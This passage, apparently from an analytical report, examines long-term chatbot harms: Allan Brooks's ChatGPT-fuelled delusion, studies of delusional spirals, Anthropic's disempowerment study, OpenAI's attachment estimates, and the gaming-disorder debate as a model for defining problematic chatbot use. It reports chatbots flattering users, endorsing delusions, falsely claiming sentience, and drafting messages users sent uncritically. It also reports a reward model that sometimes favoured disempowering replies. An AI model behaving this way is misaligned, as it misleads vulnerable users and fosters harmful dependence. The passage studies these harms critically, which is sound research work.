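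Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored. He answered that he was reporting psychological harm and asked support to send the case to the safety or legal team, but the next reply was generic advice about chatbots making things up. A third attempt, with files of excerpts attached, was no more successful.

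Adler then ran some of OpenAI's classifiers on part of the transcript. OpenAI had developed them for research with MIT and made them public, Futurism reports. OpenAI's moderation classifier for developers has no category for false beliefs or dependence, but these research classifiers are designed to detect behaviour such as excessive agreement. In a 200-message sample, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

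OpenAI therefore had suitable categories and a program that could apply them to single messages, but it lacked a process for adding up the results and acting on them. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". It is unclear whether OpenAI was running these classifiers on live conversations at the time. It had described the work with MIT as a first step and had not committed to using the tools, so there may have been no flags to see.

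It is important to add up flags because a single one is weak evidence. Suppose the classifier detects unwavering agreement in 40% of replies in ordinary conversations and 85% in delusional ones. One flag then only about doubles the odds that a conversation is delusional. But over 200 replies, the classifier would flag about 80 in an ordinary conversation and 170 in a delusional one, which are hard to confuse. OpenAI could keep this count without keeping the transcript, much like the running total in the threshold model.

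The 40% is invented, and the usefulness of counting depends heavily on the true figure. If chatbots agreed unwaveringly in 80% of ordinary replies, the expected counts would be 160 and 170, and comparing them would be nearly useless. Brooks's transcript alone can't supply the true figure because it contains no conversations with ordinary users.

It would also be unclear what to do about a high count. Adler recommends better-staffed support teams, and told Nolan that gentle nudges could persuade users to end long chats and start new ones. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and begun encouraging breaks during long sessions.

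### How a delusion keeps going

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations that 19 people had with chatbots. The researchers found these people through a survey, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and journalists. They kept only logs that contained signs of delusion. A language model labelled each message with whichever of 28 codes applied, using the three previous messages as context.

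The results resemble those from Brooks's transcript. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to continue much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. Such messages may keep people talking, but people who talk longer may also be more likely to become attached. The researchers leave both explanations open.

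*The Dynamics of Delusion* applies a statistical model to 390,447 messages, also from 19 people, to estimate who influences whom. A language model marked messages that it judged to endorse a delusion, meaning a belief that is impossible or highly implausible. Jokes, fiction and hypothetical statements did not count. The language model marked 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'. These labels contain many errors. In a test, the majority of three human raters agreed with the label on 75% of the marked chatbot messages and 67% of the marked user messages.

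The statistical model works like the earlier model of decaying influence, with delusional messages in place of daily doses and turns of conversation in place of days. For a user's next message, the model is

log-odds of a delusional message = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's delusional messages, and z₂ is the accumulated influence of the user's own. The weights β₁ and β₂ determine how strongly each affects the user's next message, and α is the user's baseline. A second equation of the same form predicts the chatbot's next message.

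| Influence | Weight (β) | Half-life, in turns | Average effect on log-odds | Messages over which raised influence persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 4 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 9 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 | 10 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 | 17 |

A user's delusional message affects the chatbot strongly and immediately, but only briefly. The chatbot's effect on the user starts out weaker but lasts longer, and overtakes the user's effect after about two turns. On average, the chatbot's own delusional messages influence it most. They raise the log-odds that its next message will be delusional by 1.09, which roughly triples the odds.

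After five turns, a chatbot message has only about 1% of its original influence on the user. But influence builds up when more delusional messages arrive before the effect of earlier ones has faded.

A safeguard that monitored only the last 20 or so messages would cover most of the influence that the model measures, and the chatbot's influence would fade within a few turns if it stopped endorsing the delusion. But the short half-lives don't show that the beliefs faded quickly. The model predicts what people write, and they may keep believing something after they stop writing about it. It also gives each person a separate baseline, which would absorb any effect that lasted throughout that person's log.

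To test whether chatbots influence users at all, the researchers removed the chatbot-to-user pathway and refitted the model. The fit became much worse, with a test statistic of 2,988, when anything above about 8 would be statistically significant. The chatbot's earlier messages therefore help predict whether the user's next message will be delusional, even when the model includes the user's own earlier messages.

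Prediction is weaker evidence than an experiment. A user might hint at a theory too vaguely for the message to count as delusional, then state it in full after the chatbot spells it out. The model would attribute the user's second message partly to the chatbot, even if the user had believed the theory all along.

Starting a new chat, as users are advised to do, can help because a chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones. A new chat doesn't include the model's earlier endorsements unless a memory feature carries them over. This may also be why Gemini could help Brooks. A long history helps a monitor find patterns but can mislead the model that writes the replies, so companies could give more of it to the monitor than to the model.

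### Severe patterns among ordinary users

Cases selected because they ended badly can't show how common such conversations are. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for this. It studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, using language models to analyse them so that researchers did not have to read users' messages. A small model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales.

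The main scales measure what Sharma and colleagues call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could give the user false beliefs about reality, if the user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, or if the chatbot takes over decisions and actions that should reflect the user's own values. The researchers say "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user values or does later. Other scales cover conditions that might make disempowerment worse, including emotional attachment and dependence.

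Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe forms of the other two were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. These averages are low partly because about 40% of Claude conversations are about software, and under 1% of those showed moderate or severe potential of any kind. The rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

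Some conversations showed signs that harm had already occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and sometimes acted on them. In 0.018%, they had acted in a way that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message the chatbot drafted and immediately regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably minimums, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

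Severe cases involving false beliefs usually escalated as the user sought confirmation, the chatbot gave it, and the user built on the answer. Cases in which users handed over judgements and decisions were usually more stable. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked the chatbot to write romantic messages, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges, and sent them with few or no changes. A per-response rule could catch a chatbot that confirms a conspiracy, but many of these drafts would be acceptable if the user had asked only once.

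Even a long conversation doesn't show a user's whole history with a chatbot. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately, so if the student started a new chat every evening, forty evenings would count as forty unrelated conversations. Their scale for dependence is based mainly on how well users manage without the chatbot and how distressed they are when it is unavailable, not on how much they use it. This sensibly avoids treating every frequent user as dependent, but it makes the rating depend on what users reveal.

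The study also counts losing a skill as disempowerment only if the person needs that skill to understand the world, make judgements or act according to their values. This excludes most loss of skill. The study's example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. A student who could no longer solve statistics problems might not count either, even if she had wanted to learn.

More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a generous test on a four-level scale. It would count as agreement if the model chose "severe" and the human chose "moderate", and the headline figures depend on the distinction between those two levels.

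In a separate analysis of conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. This supports Anderson and colleagues' objection to training on immediate ratings, although people who leave feedback may not be typical. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that could be used to score replies in Anthropic-style training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave the higher score to the reply with more disempowerment potential.

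OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because its responses were too flattering. In an explanation quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time".

### Counting users and counting messages

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people.

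The rates for users and messages differ because most messages from an attached user are about something else. If 100,000 users send an average of 50 messages each in a week, then by OpenAI's figures 150 of the users and 1,500 of the five million messages show signs of attachment. That is an average of ten messages for each of the 150 users, which is a fifth of their messages if they write as much as everybody else, or one in 20 if they write four times as much.

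A classifier that judges each message separately would therefore pass most of what these users write. But identifying them doesn't necessarily require a long history, because a single clear message can be enough to put someone in the 0.15%.

Neither figure shows how long attachment lasts. If the same 150 people showed signs every week, they would be 0.15% of users over the year, which would suggest lasting dependence in a small group. If 150 different people did so each week, the yearly total would be 7,800, or 7.8% of users, which would suggest brief attachment in a much larger group. OpenAI could distinguish these patterns by publishing how many of the users it identifies in one week show signs again a month later.

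The user figure also gives equal weight to someone who made one affectionate remark and someone who mostly wrote affectionate messages. The message figure gives more weight to the second person, but it would fall if other users sent ChatGPT more messages about unrelated topics, such as cooking. Both figures leave out users who are attached but never express it.

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve, and that some false alarms are unavoidable when events are this rare. Outsiders also have to trust the company's choice of what to publish. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to release analyses that reflect well on them.

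### People who use companion apps

Attachment is much more common among people who use apps designed for it. Nguyen and colleagues found behaviours relevant to overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations they studied. Their logs came from 110 adults in an earlier survey of 303 Replika and Character.AI users, 167 of whom agreed to donate their data. The 63.2% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 0.15%, because it includes much milder behaviour. The most common sign was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, for example by asking about its life as a spy.

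A few people accounted for most of the signs. Among conversations with any signs, half had four or fewer messages containing one, while the five conversations with the most had 61% of all such messages. Averaging across users would hide this group, as it can in studies of screen time. A rule that counted signs within each user's history would easily identify them.

Detecting that someone was replacing friends with a chatbot would be much harder. Nguyen and colleagues found only five messages in which users indicated they didn't need to talk to other people, and one that showed a user compulsively returning to the chatbot. These were the two behaviours that none of their automated detectors could recognise. Of the 117 instances of harm they identified, 19 concerned dependency and only one concerned a chatbot displacing a human relationship.

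Displacement could still be common, because the annotators recorded a harm only if the conversation linked it to the chatbot. That rule reasonably prevents them from blaming the app for every problem a user mentions, but people seldom tell a chatbot that it is the reason they have stopped seeing someone.

Questionnaires can fill some of this gap. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a companion app modelled on Character.AI and followed 102 Australian residents for two weeks. All had used such apps before, and the researchers excluded people with serious mental health conditions. Participants talked to a character of their choice for about ten minutes a day for a week, then stopped for a week. They reported their mood three times a day during the first week and answered a depression questionnaire at the start and after each week.

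The researchers grouped participants by their initial levels of depression, loneliness and social anxiety. Fifty-seven people scored low on all three, 23 scored high on all three, and 12 were mainly anxious. The remaining 10, the "mild distress" group, were lonely and anxious and had moderate depression scores.

Mood tended to improve during each day's conversations, although the improvement was not statistically significant in the anxious group. However, the anxious group's mood declined over the first six days. Depression scores in the mild distress group fell during the week of use and rose again in the week after it. Asking these users how they felt straight after a conversation would have given too favourable an impression.

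The evidence for a later decline is weak, however. Deng and colleagues examined several overlapping periods in each of four groups, so a few significant results could easily occur by chance. They report a significant rise in depression scores in the mild distress group (p = 0.040), but their test statistic of 1.05 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29. The group had only ten people, so the rise may be due to chance.

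Even a real rise would be hard to interpret, because there was no comparison group without a companion. People chosen for their high depression scores often score lower the next time, whatever they do in between. If they did get worse after stopping, they may have been missing a source of comfort, which could mean either that they had depended on it or that it had been helping them.

Deng and colleagues also ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on all 17,305 exchanges and checked the flagged ones by hand. A company that used these flags to decide whom to protect would have focused most on the users who seemed to need it least. The group with low distress had the highest proportion of flagged exchanges, at 24%, compared with 6% to 11% in the three more vulnerable groups. Most of the flags were for violence or harassment, which are common in role-play.

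### Which came first?

Many people turn to AI companions because they already feel bad. Deng and colleagues interviewed 16 users before the trial. One goes to a favourite character whenever their emotions are "breaking", and another was lonely and bored and wanted someone to talk to.

Other interviews suggest the opposite effect. One participant felt relieved and comforted while chatting, then realised they would now rather talk to the character than to people, and felt bad about it.

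Brooks's case is stronger evidence of cause than most. He had no earlier mental illness, his beliefs developed during the conversations, and their content came partly from ChatGPT. In drug safety, doctors also check whether symptoms stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug. That test is less helpful here because Brooks seems to have given up on ChatGPT after he began to doubt it, so his recovery may have been the reason he ended his heavy use, not the result of ending it.

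The best-documented cases are the least representative. Journalists had investigated the lives of some participants in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* and confirmed events described in their logs, but these people attracted attention because something had gone badly wrong. Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations are a random sample, but nobody knows what happened to the users afterward. OpenAI and MIT came closer to combining the two kinds of evidence when they surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users about their well-being, as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes. Repeating such surveys and matching the answers with each person's logs would help show whether changes in their chats came before or after changes in their well-being.

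## Diagnosis and surveys: the gaming-disorder dispute and problematic chatbot use

Matching surveys with chat logs would show how people's well-being changed, but researchers would still have to decide which changes amount to harm. Psychiatrists have faced this problem with video games. No single session makes a player ill, yet some people play until they fail at school or lose a job. In 2019, after years of argument, the World Health Organization (WHO) recognised gaming disorder as a diagnosis. Researchers who study heavy chatbot use have adopted many of the same criteria and drawn many of the same objections.

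### How psychiatry defined a harm of repeated use

Psychiatrists mainly use two manuals to classify mental disorders: the American Psychiatric Association's DSM and the WHO's ICD, which covers all diseases. *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* (Nagata, Helmer and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of gaming addiction to "Junk-Time Junkies", a 1983 article in a school counselling journal. In the 1990s, researchers assessed players using criteria for pathological gambling. The fifth edition of the DSM (2013) listed "internet gaming disorder" as a condition for further study, which is not an official diagnosis. The eleventh revision of the ICD made gaming disorder a full diagnosis.

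| Feature | DSM-5 (2013) | ICD-11 (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with games | Counts towards five | Not included |
| Withdrawal symptoms when unable to play | Counts towards five | Not included |
| Tolerance, a need to play more and more | Counts towards five | Not included |
| Failed attempts to control playing | Counts towards five | Required, as impaired control |
| Loss of interest in other activities | Counts towards five | Required, as rising priority of gaming |
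| Continued playing despite problems | Counts towards five | Required |
| Deceiving others about playing | Counts towards five | Not included |
| Playing to escape a bad mood | Counts towards five | Not included |
| Risking or losing a relationship, job or education | Counts towards five | Covered by the impairment requirement |

Under the DSM-5, a person must meet at least five of the nine criteria within 12 months and have significant distress or impairment. The ICD-11 requires all three of its features, normally for at least 12 months, and gaming must seriously damage the person's family life, education, work or another important area. Neither manual sets a number of hours. *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025), a review of the two definitions, says that frequent gaming isn't enough for an ICD-11 diagnosis without the other features.

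The DSM-5 criteria allow 256 combinations of symptoms, and two people with five symptoms each may have only one in common. A teenager could meet the criteria for preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, deception and escape while doing well at school and seeing plenty of friends. The requirement for distress or impairment might then rule out a diagnosis, but a survey that only counts symptoms would include the teenager.

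The student from earlier sections would be hard to diagnose under either definition. After three months she has withdrawn from her friends, but a clinician who followed the usual 12-month requirement would have to wait another nine months. The requirement prevents clinicians from diagnosing someone who simply played all summer, but it also means that a diagnosis usually comes after much of the harm. The ICD-11 partly addresses this with a separate category, hazardous gaming, for patterns that make harm more likely but don't amount to a disorder.

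### The case against the diagnosis

In November 2016, while the ICD-11 was still a draft, 26 scholars wrote to the WHO asking it to drop the proposed gaming disorder diagnosis. They published the letter as *Scholars’ open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder* (Aarseth, Bean and colleagues, 2017). One signatory was Andrew Przybylski, who had studied the well-being of English teenagers at different levels of screen use. The group accepted that some players have serious problems because of the time they spend on games, but doubted that a new disorder was the right explanation.

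Aarseth and colleagues objected first to the evidence. Few studies involved patients, and those that did were small. Most researchers relied on surveys, in which some teenagers give extreme answers for fun, inflating the estimates. To show that the field also had no agreed list of symptoms, they cited a critique of the DSM-5 criteria signed by 28 researchers.

They also objected that the criteria came from substance addiction and gambling. Tolerance to a drug means the body has adapted and needs a larger dose for the same effect, but a player who wants more time may just have joined a team or reached a harder level. Aarseth and colleagues argue that thinking a lot about games, playing to improve one's mood, and lying to parents about playing time can all be normal for regular players. Criteria that healthy players often meet produce many false positives. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 players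 have a serious problem. A questionnaire that identifies 18 of them but also flags 5% of the other 980 would flag 49 healthy players, almost three for each real case it finds.

The letter warned that an official diagnosis would lock research into a "confirmatory approach". Researchers using this approach take the criteria for substance addiction, replace the drug with an everyday activity, and turn the result into a questionnaire. Some people will score highly, and the researchers report them as addicts without testing whether the criteria suit the activity. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* (Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) cites a satirical study that followed the same procedure and classified 69% of its participants as addicted to spending time with their friends offline.

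Finally, Aarseth and colleagues feared the effect on people who were not ill. Parents might restrict or punish children for an ordinary hobby. Some children had already been put in military-style camps for gaming addiction, and reports of abuse followed. Patients who play all day because they are depressed might also be treated for gaming while their depression goes untreated.

### The clinicians' reply

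The WHO had been consulting experts since 2014. According to Musetti and colleagues, 66 experts from 25 countries took part in its meetings, under rules on conflicts of interest. Vladimir Poznyak of the WHO, quoted in *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder*, expected the new category to help people get appropriate diagnosis and treatment. Saunders, Hao and colleagues, in *Gaming disorder*, also defended it as an important condition to diagnose, manage and prevent. Their co-authors included several signatories of the critique that Aarseth and colleagues had cited, including its lead author, Mark Griffiths. Some critics of the DSM-5 criteria therefore still supported a diagnosis of gaming disorder.

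*Functional impairment matters in the screening and diagnosis of gaming disorder* responds to the fear of false positives. The ICD-11 requires functional impairment caused by gaming, so a keen player whose life is going well doesn't qualify for the diagnosis. According to the paper, misinformation is more likely to cause moral panic than a clear diagnostic system is.

*Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (2018) argues more generally that the decision should depend on clinical evidence and public health needs, as it would for any other disease. It also warns that the gaming industry has an interest in denying the problem, and that arguments from scholars in media psychology and related fields may support that position. The industry's interest is a reason to examine those arguments carefully, but it doesn't rebut them. Aarseth and colleagues declared no affiliation with the industry and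 no funding from it.

Most of the ten published commentaries on the critics' letter favoured the diagnosis. In their reply, *A weak scientific basis for gaming disorder* (2018), van Rooij, Ferguson and colleagues acknowledged this and conceded that a formal diagnosis could have benefits, but still thought the risks to society and public health outweighed them. They asked the WHO to wait, arguing that a formal disorder needs much stronger evidence than a research topic does.

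The impairment requirement answers the worry about keen players well. It is a weaker answer to the claim that gaming is often a way of coping with something else, because a depressed person who plays all day may be badly impaired. Musetti and colleagues describe a study of 3,034 adolescents in Singapore in which the researchers concluded that problematic gaming was better understood as a consequence of other conditions, particularly mood disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Nagata and colleagues answer that many psychiatric conditions occur together, and that a harmful way of coping can itself become a disorder. That is a good reason to treat such patients, but a clinician must still judge how much of the damage gaming caused. The same question arises about the student's chatbot and her isolation.

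### How the criteria change the count

Published estimates of how many people have gaming disorder range from 0.3% to 17.7%, according to *Estimated prevalence of gaming disorder based on ICD-11 and DSM-5 frameworks* (de Ternay, Simon and colleagues, 2026). Studies differ in their samples as well as their questionnaires, so de Ternay and colleagues applied the ICD-11 and DSM-5 definitions to the same 2,620 young men at a Swiss army recruitment centre. Conscription covers almost all Swiss men of that age, and 96% of those eligible agreed to take part, so the sample contains far fewer people who volunteered because of a special interest in games than an online survey would.

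Ninety-five men (3.83%) met the DSM-5 criteria for a gaming disorder, and 63 (2.48%) met the ICD-11 criteria. Only 30 met both, fewer than a quarter of the 128 who met at least one.

De Ternay and colleagues suggest that the ICD-11 identifies fewer but more severe cases. Their results on depression fit this. Among men who had played in the past year, those who screened positive for depression had 4.42 times the odds of gaming disorder under the ICD-11 and 2.37 times under the DSM-5. Anxiety was associated only with the DSM-5 definition, perhaps because anxious people often play to escape their worries. But if the ICD-11 were only a stricter test for the same condition, most of the 63 men who met its definition should also have met the DSM-5 definition, and 33 were not recorded as doing so. Some may have left DSM-5 questions blank. The study also relied on a ten-minute questionnaire, and no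 clinician checked whether gaming had damaged the men's lives.

De Ternay and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the two definitions agree much better among people who seek treatment. A chatbot company would face the harder case, because it would be screening a general population in which most people are well.

Questionnaires can also miss people who are unwell. Bore, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *Who seeks treatment for gaming?*, studied 107 patients at a Swedish clinic who played for an average of 50 hours a week. Clinicians diagnosed gaming disorder in 80% of them, but only 30% scored above the cut-off on a questionnaire based on the ICD-11. The gap was widest among those aged 13 to 15:

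| Assessment of patients aged 13 to 15 | Share identified as having a problem |
|---|---|
| Clinician's diagnosis | 86% |
| Patient's own answers, ICD-11 questionnaire | 15% |
| Patient's own answers, DSM-5 questionnaire | 11% |
| Parent's answers, a different questionnaire | 95% |

Parents had referred most of these teenagers to the clinic, so the parents were bound to report problems, and the teenagers may have had reasons to deny them. The clinicians had about three sessions with each patient and access to medical records, but they still had to decide how much impairment was enough for a diagnosis. They diagnosed 80% of the patients, although they separately rated everyday functioning as significantly impaired in only 69%.

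A diagnosis may also not last. In another study that Musetti and colleagues describe, 60.4% of the participants with a diagnosis had a different one a year later, even though the overall rate of gaming disorder had barely changed. Loss of control and loss of interest in other activities were the least stable criteria. Many of these cases were mild, and mild cases are more likely to come and go. The rate can therefore stay steady while the people affected change, and the same might be true of OpenAI's weekly estimate of emotional attachment.

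### Enthusiasm and harm on social media

The confirmatory approach often relies on the "components model" of addiction, in which every addiction has six features: salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), tolerance (the person needs more and more of it), using the activity to change one's mood, relapse after attempts to cut down, withdrawal symptoms, and conflict with other people or responsibilities. Many short questionnaires have one question for each feature and are scored by adding up the answers.

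Adding up the six features makes sense only if they all measure the same thing. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues tested this on 2,761 Spanish pupils, with an average age of nearly 15, who completed the two most widely used questionnaires on problematic social media use. They used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. For both questionnaires, two groups fitted the answers better than one, with salience and tolerance in one group and the remaining features in the other.

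The two groups of features were also related to mental health in opposite ways. Pupils with more mood modification, relapse, withdrawal and conflict were more depressed, anxious and lonely, and less satisfied with life. Salience and tolerance were associated with less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and with higher self-esteem. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues propose calling these two features "engagement indicators" and leaving them out of assessments of harm.

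The analysis included both groups of features at once. Among pupils who were similar in relapse, withdrawal and the rest, those who were more absorbed in social media tended to feel better. This doesn't mean that teenagers who think about social media all day are happier in general. The pupils all came from schools in two Spanish cities and answered only once, and only two questions in each questionnaire measured engagement. But the result is a good reason to distrust any total score that gives points for both enthusiasm and failing to stop.

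The findings don't fully support the ICD-11 either. Withdrawal and mood modification grouped with the harmful features in this study, and the ICD-11 includes neither. Omitting withdrawal matters for chatbots because distress when the chatbot is unavailable is central to emotional dependence. A company that copied the ICD-11 criteria would leave out withdrawal, which this study links to poor mental health.

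### Measuring "ChatGPT addiction"

Neither manual recognises a disorder of chatbot use, but researchers have produced at least seven questionnaires for it, according to a review by the psychiatrist Vasiliu (2026), *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has 11 items covering preoccupation, loss of control and damage to daily life, and its developers tested it on 1,040 Taiwanese adults. Another scale has six items that closely follow the components model. A third, the Generative Artificial Intelligence Addiction scale, was adapted from one for addiction to the Chinese messaging app WeChat.

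On these scales, 17.14% of several thousand Chinese adolescents were dependent on AI at first, and 24.19% were after a school term. In a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe, 32.7% had addictive patterns of use. The figures aren't comparable, because the researchers used different questionnaires and definitions. In the Zimbabwean study, unreliable access to the internet and to devices also led students to use chatbots in long bursts, which could easily look like a loss of control on a questionnaire.

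Vasiliu identifies a risk of circularity. If researchers adapt survey items from the symptoms of smartphone addiction, people who agree with those items will appear to have a similar addiction. High scores can't establish that chatbot addiction exists, or that it differs from older forms of problematic internet use. The scales do measure more than enthusiasm, since scores on the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale rise with depression. But depressed people may simply use chatbots to feel better. In the study of Chinese adolescents, earlier anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression.

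Ciudad-Fernández also co-wrote the best-known critique of these scales, *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025). It argues that researchers shouldn't treat intensive use of ChatGPT as an illness without clear evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and functional impairment. Vasiliu takes this objection seriously and advances no new diagnosis, but also wants clinicians to watch for people who have lost control or whose lives are suffering. He proposes four provisional signs of problematic use:

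- loss of control, such as failed attempts to cut down
- damage to study, work or social life
- emotional reliance on the chatbot to regulate mood or cope with distress
- continued use despite knowing about the negative consequences

Three of these closely match the ICD-11 approach. Emotional reliance is a more doubtful sign. Nagata and colleagues note that players with and without gaming disorder both use games to escape negative emotions, and someone who talks to a chatbot after a bad day may be coping quite well. Vasiliu doesn't specify how many of the signs a person needs, so it is unclear whether emotional reliance and one other sign would be enough.

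The terms cause confusion because researchers define them differently. Vasiliu ranks problematic use, dependence and addiction from least to most severe. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) instead defines dependence as making a tool part of one's routine because it is useful, overreliance as trusting it more than it deserves, and addiction as compulsive use despite harm. The 119 software practitioners surveyed mostly described dependence in this mild sense. Many turned to a chatbot before consulting documentation or a colleague, but still checked its answers. Few reported emotional attachment or difficulty moderating their use.

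A programmer like this might use a chatbot all day, think about it often, want more of it each month and be annoyed when it was down. Someone who reported all this would score high on a scale built from the components model, but the score would be poor evidence of an illness. The programmer or the team might still lose something if the programmer consulted colleagues less often.

In a contrasting case from Vasiliu's review, a 50-year-old man with a history of depression created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on an idol he admired, and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered, and he couldn't stop thinking about the idol. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two characters who resembled caring sisters and excluded romance from the conversations. He improved over the next ten days. One case can't show that the change of characters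 caused the improvement. But he was impaired at a level of use that would be unremarkable for the programmer, and his treatment changed what the chatbot wrote instead of banning its use.

### A survey one year later

Most studies of problematic chatbot use survey people only once. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) is a rare exception that followed up 149 American adults who had completed a five-week experiment in the summer of 2024. During the experiment, 89 talked to an AI system for at least ten minutes a day about matters such as stress and personal struggles, while the other 60 used AI as usual. The first group became more attached to the AI, but neither group reported more dependence.

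At the end of the experiment, participants rated how much they used AI for practical help, entertainment, companionship or escape. A year later, 114 of them filled in a version of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which is scored from 1 to 5. They also reported how often they used AI and for what purposes.

People whose overall motivation was one standard deviation higher in 2024 scored about 0.37 points higher on problematic use in 2025. The association held for all four types of motivation, but the data weren't enough to show that any one type mattered more than the others. People who had used AI for company or escape at all scored about half a point higher than those who hadn't.

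Suh and colleagues then asked whether frequency or purpose of use better explained the association. Emotional purposes (using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties) accounted for about 60% of it, while frequency accounted for 18%. Even among people who wanted practical help, problematic use was mostly associated with emotional purposes. The researchers conclude that companies should watch for a drift towards emotional use instead of relying on hours of use or trying to identify vulnerable people in advance.

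The comparison between purpose and frequency is less convincing than it looks. The original scale covers turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Asking people whether they use AI to manage their feelings partly repeats that question, so the two answers should agree whether or not emotional use does any harm. Both answers also came from the same survey. Nobody had recorded participants' purposes in 2024, so the study couldn't observe a drift, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that detecting one would require repeated measurements.

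The researchers also dropped the scale's items on withdrawal (anxiety when ChatGPT is unavailable) and relapse (failed attempts to use it less), because another questionnaire in the survey covered similar topics. They added an item on becoming fully absorbed when using AI. In the study of Spanish teenagers, withdrawal and relapse were among the features linked to poor mental health, while absorption resembles the harmless enthusiasm that Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues want to exclude. The revised score may therefore measure enthusiasm more, and loss of control less, than the original did.

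Few participants had a problem. The average score was 1.62, only seven people scored above the midpoint of 3, and nobody averaged 4 or more. People who didn't return for the second survey were younger and more impulsive than those who did, and more of them had reported a mental health condition (74% versus 47%). The study can show differences among people who were mostly fine, but not how someone comes to lose control. It also measured problematic use only in 2025, so the highest scorers may already have had the same problem a year earlier.

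The most useful causal evidence comes from comparing the original groups. Five weeks of assigned emotional conversations left no detectable difference in problematic use a year later. This counts against a large, lasting effect from a short period of use. But with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the comparison would usually miss a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation. It also can't show what a year of such conversations would do.

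### Defining harm without counting hours

Neither side of the gaming dispute proposes to diagnose people by how long they play, and the critics' main complaint about false positives concerns people who play a lot without being harmed by it. Persistence, loss of control and functional impairment distinguish the man with five virtual lovers from the programmer, whereas ranking them by hours would wrongly make the programmer look like the more serious case. Studies of screen time have also found that hours explain little of the variation in well-being, and Anthropic's scale for dependence does not treat frequent use as a sign of dependence.

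For the student, this suggests asking whether she has tried and failed to cut down, whether the pattern has lasted, and whether her studies or friendships have suffered. Suppose her flatmate talks to his Spanish tutor for twice as long, but stops easily in exam week and still sees his friends. A limit based on hours would restrict him first, even though she is more likely to meet a definition based on impairment.

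These features describe what happens between conversations and in the rest of the person's life, not within a single response. A per-response rule can forbid a reply that encourages someone to stay online after they have said they want to stop. But failed attempts to cut down don't occur within a reply, so a rule applied only to the reply cannot count them.

The definition also fits some longitudinal harms well, such as emotional dependence and withdrawal from friends, but fits others less well. Allan Brooks's false beliefs developed within three weeks, while the definition usually requires 12 months, and the content of his beliefs mattered more than his difficulty logging off. A programmer who gradually forgets how to work without AI may have full control over its use, feel no distress and do well at work until it is unavailable. Companies would need separate definitions for false beliefs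 and loss of skill.

### What a diagnosis leaves out

A diagnosis describes a person's condition, not the product they used. The ICD-11 divides gaming disorder into mainly online and mainly offline forms but otherwise uses one definition for every game, so two players can receive the same diagnosis after playing games with completely different designs. Similarly, a developer who learned that 1% of its chatbot's users had lost control of their use wouldn't know from that figure whether to change the flattery, the memory feature or the notifications, or whether those users would have had the same trouble with another product.

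One paper covered in Vasiliu's review suggests that four features matter: responses that are not fully predictable, almost instant answers, notifications that invite users back, and empathetic, agreeable replies. A reviewer could judge only the last of these by reading a response. The explanation that all four stimulate the brain's reward system remains a hypothesis.

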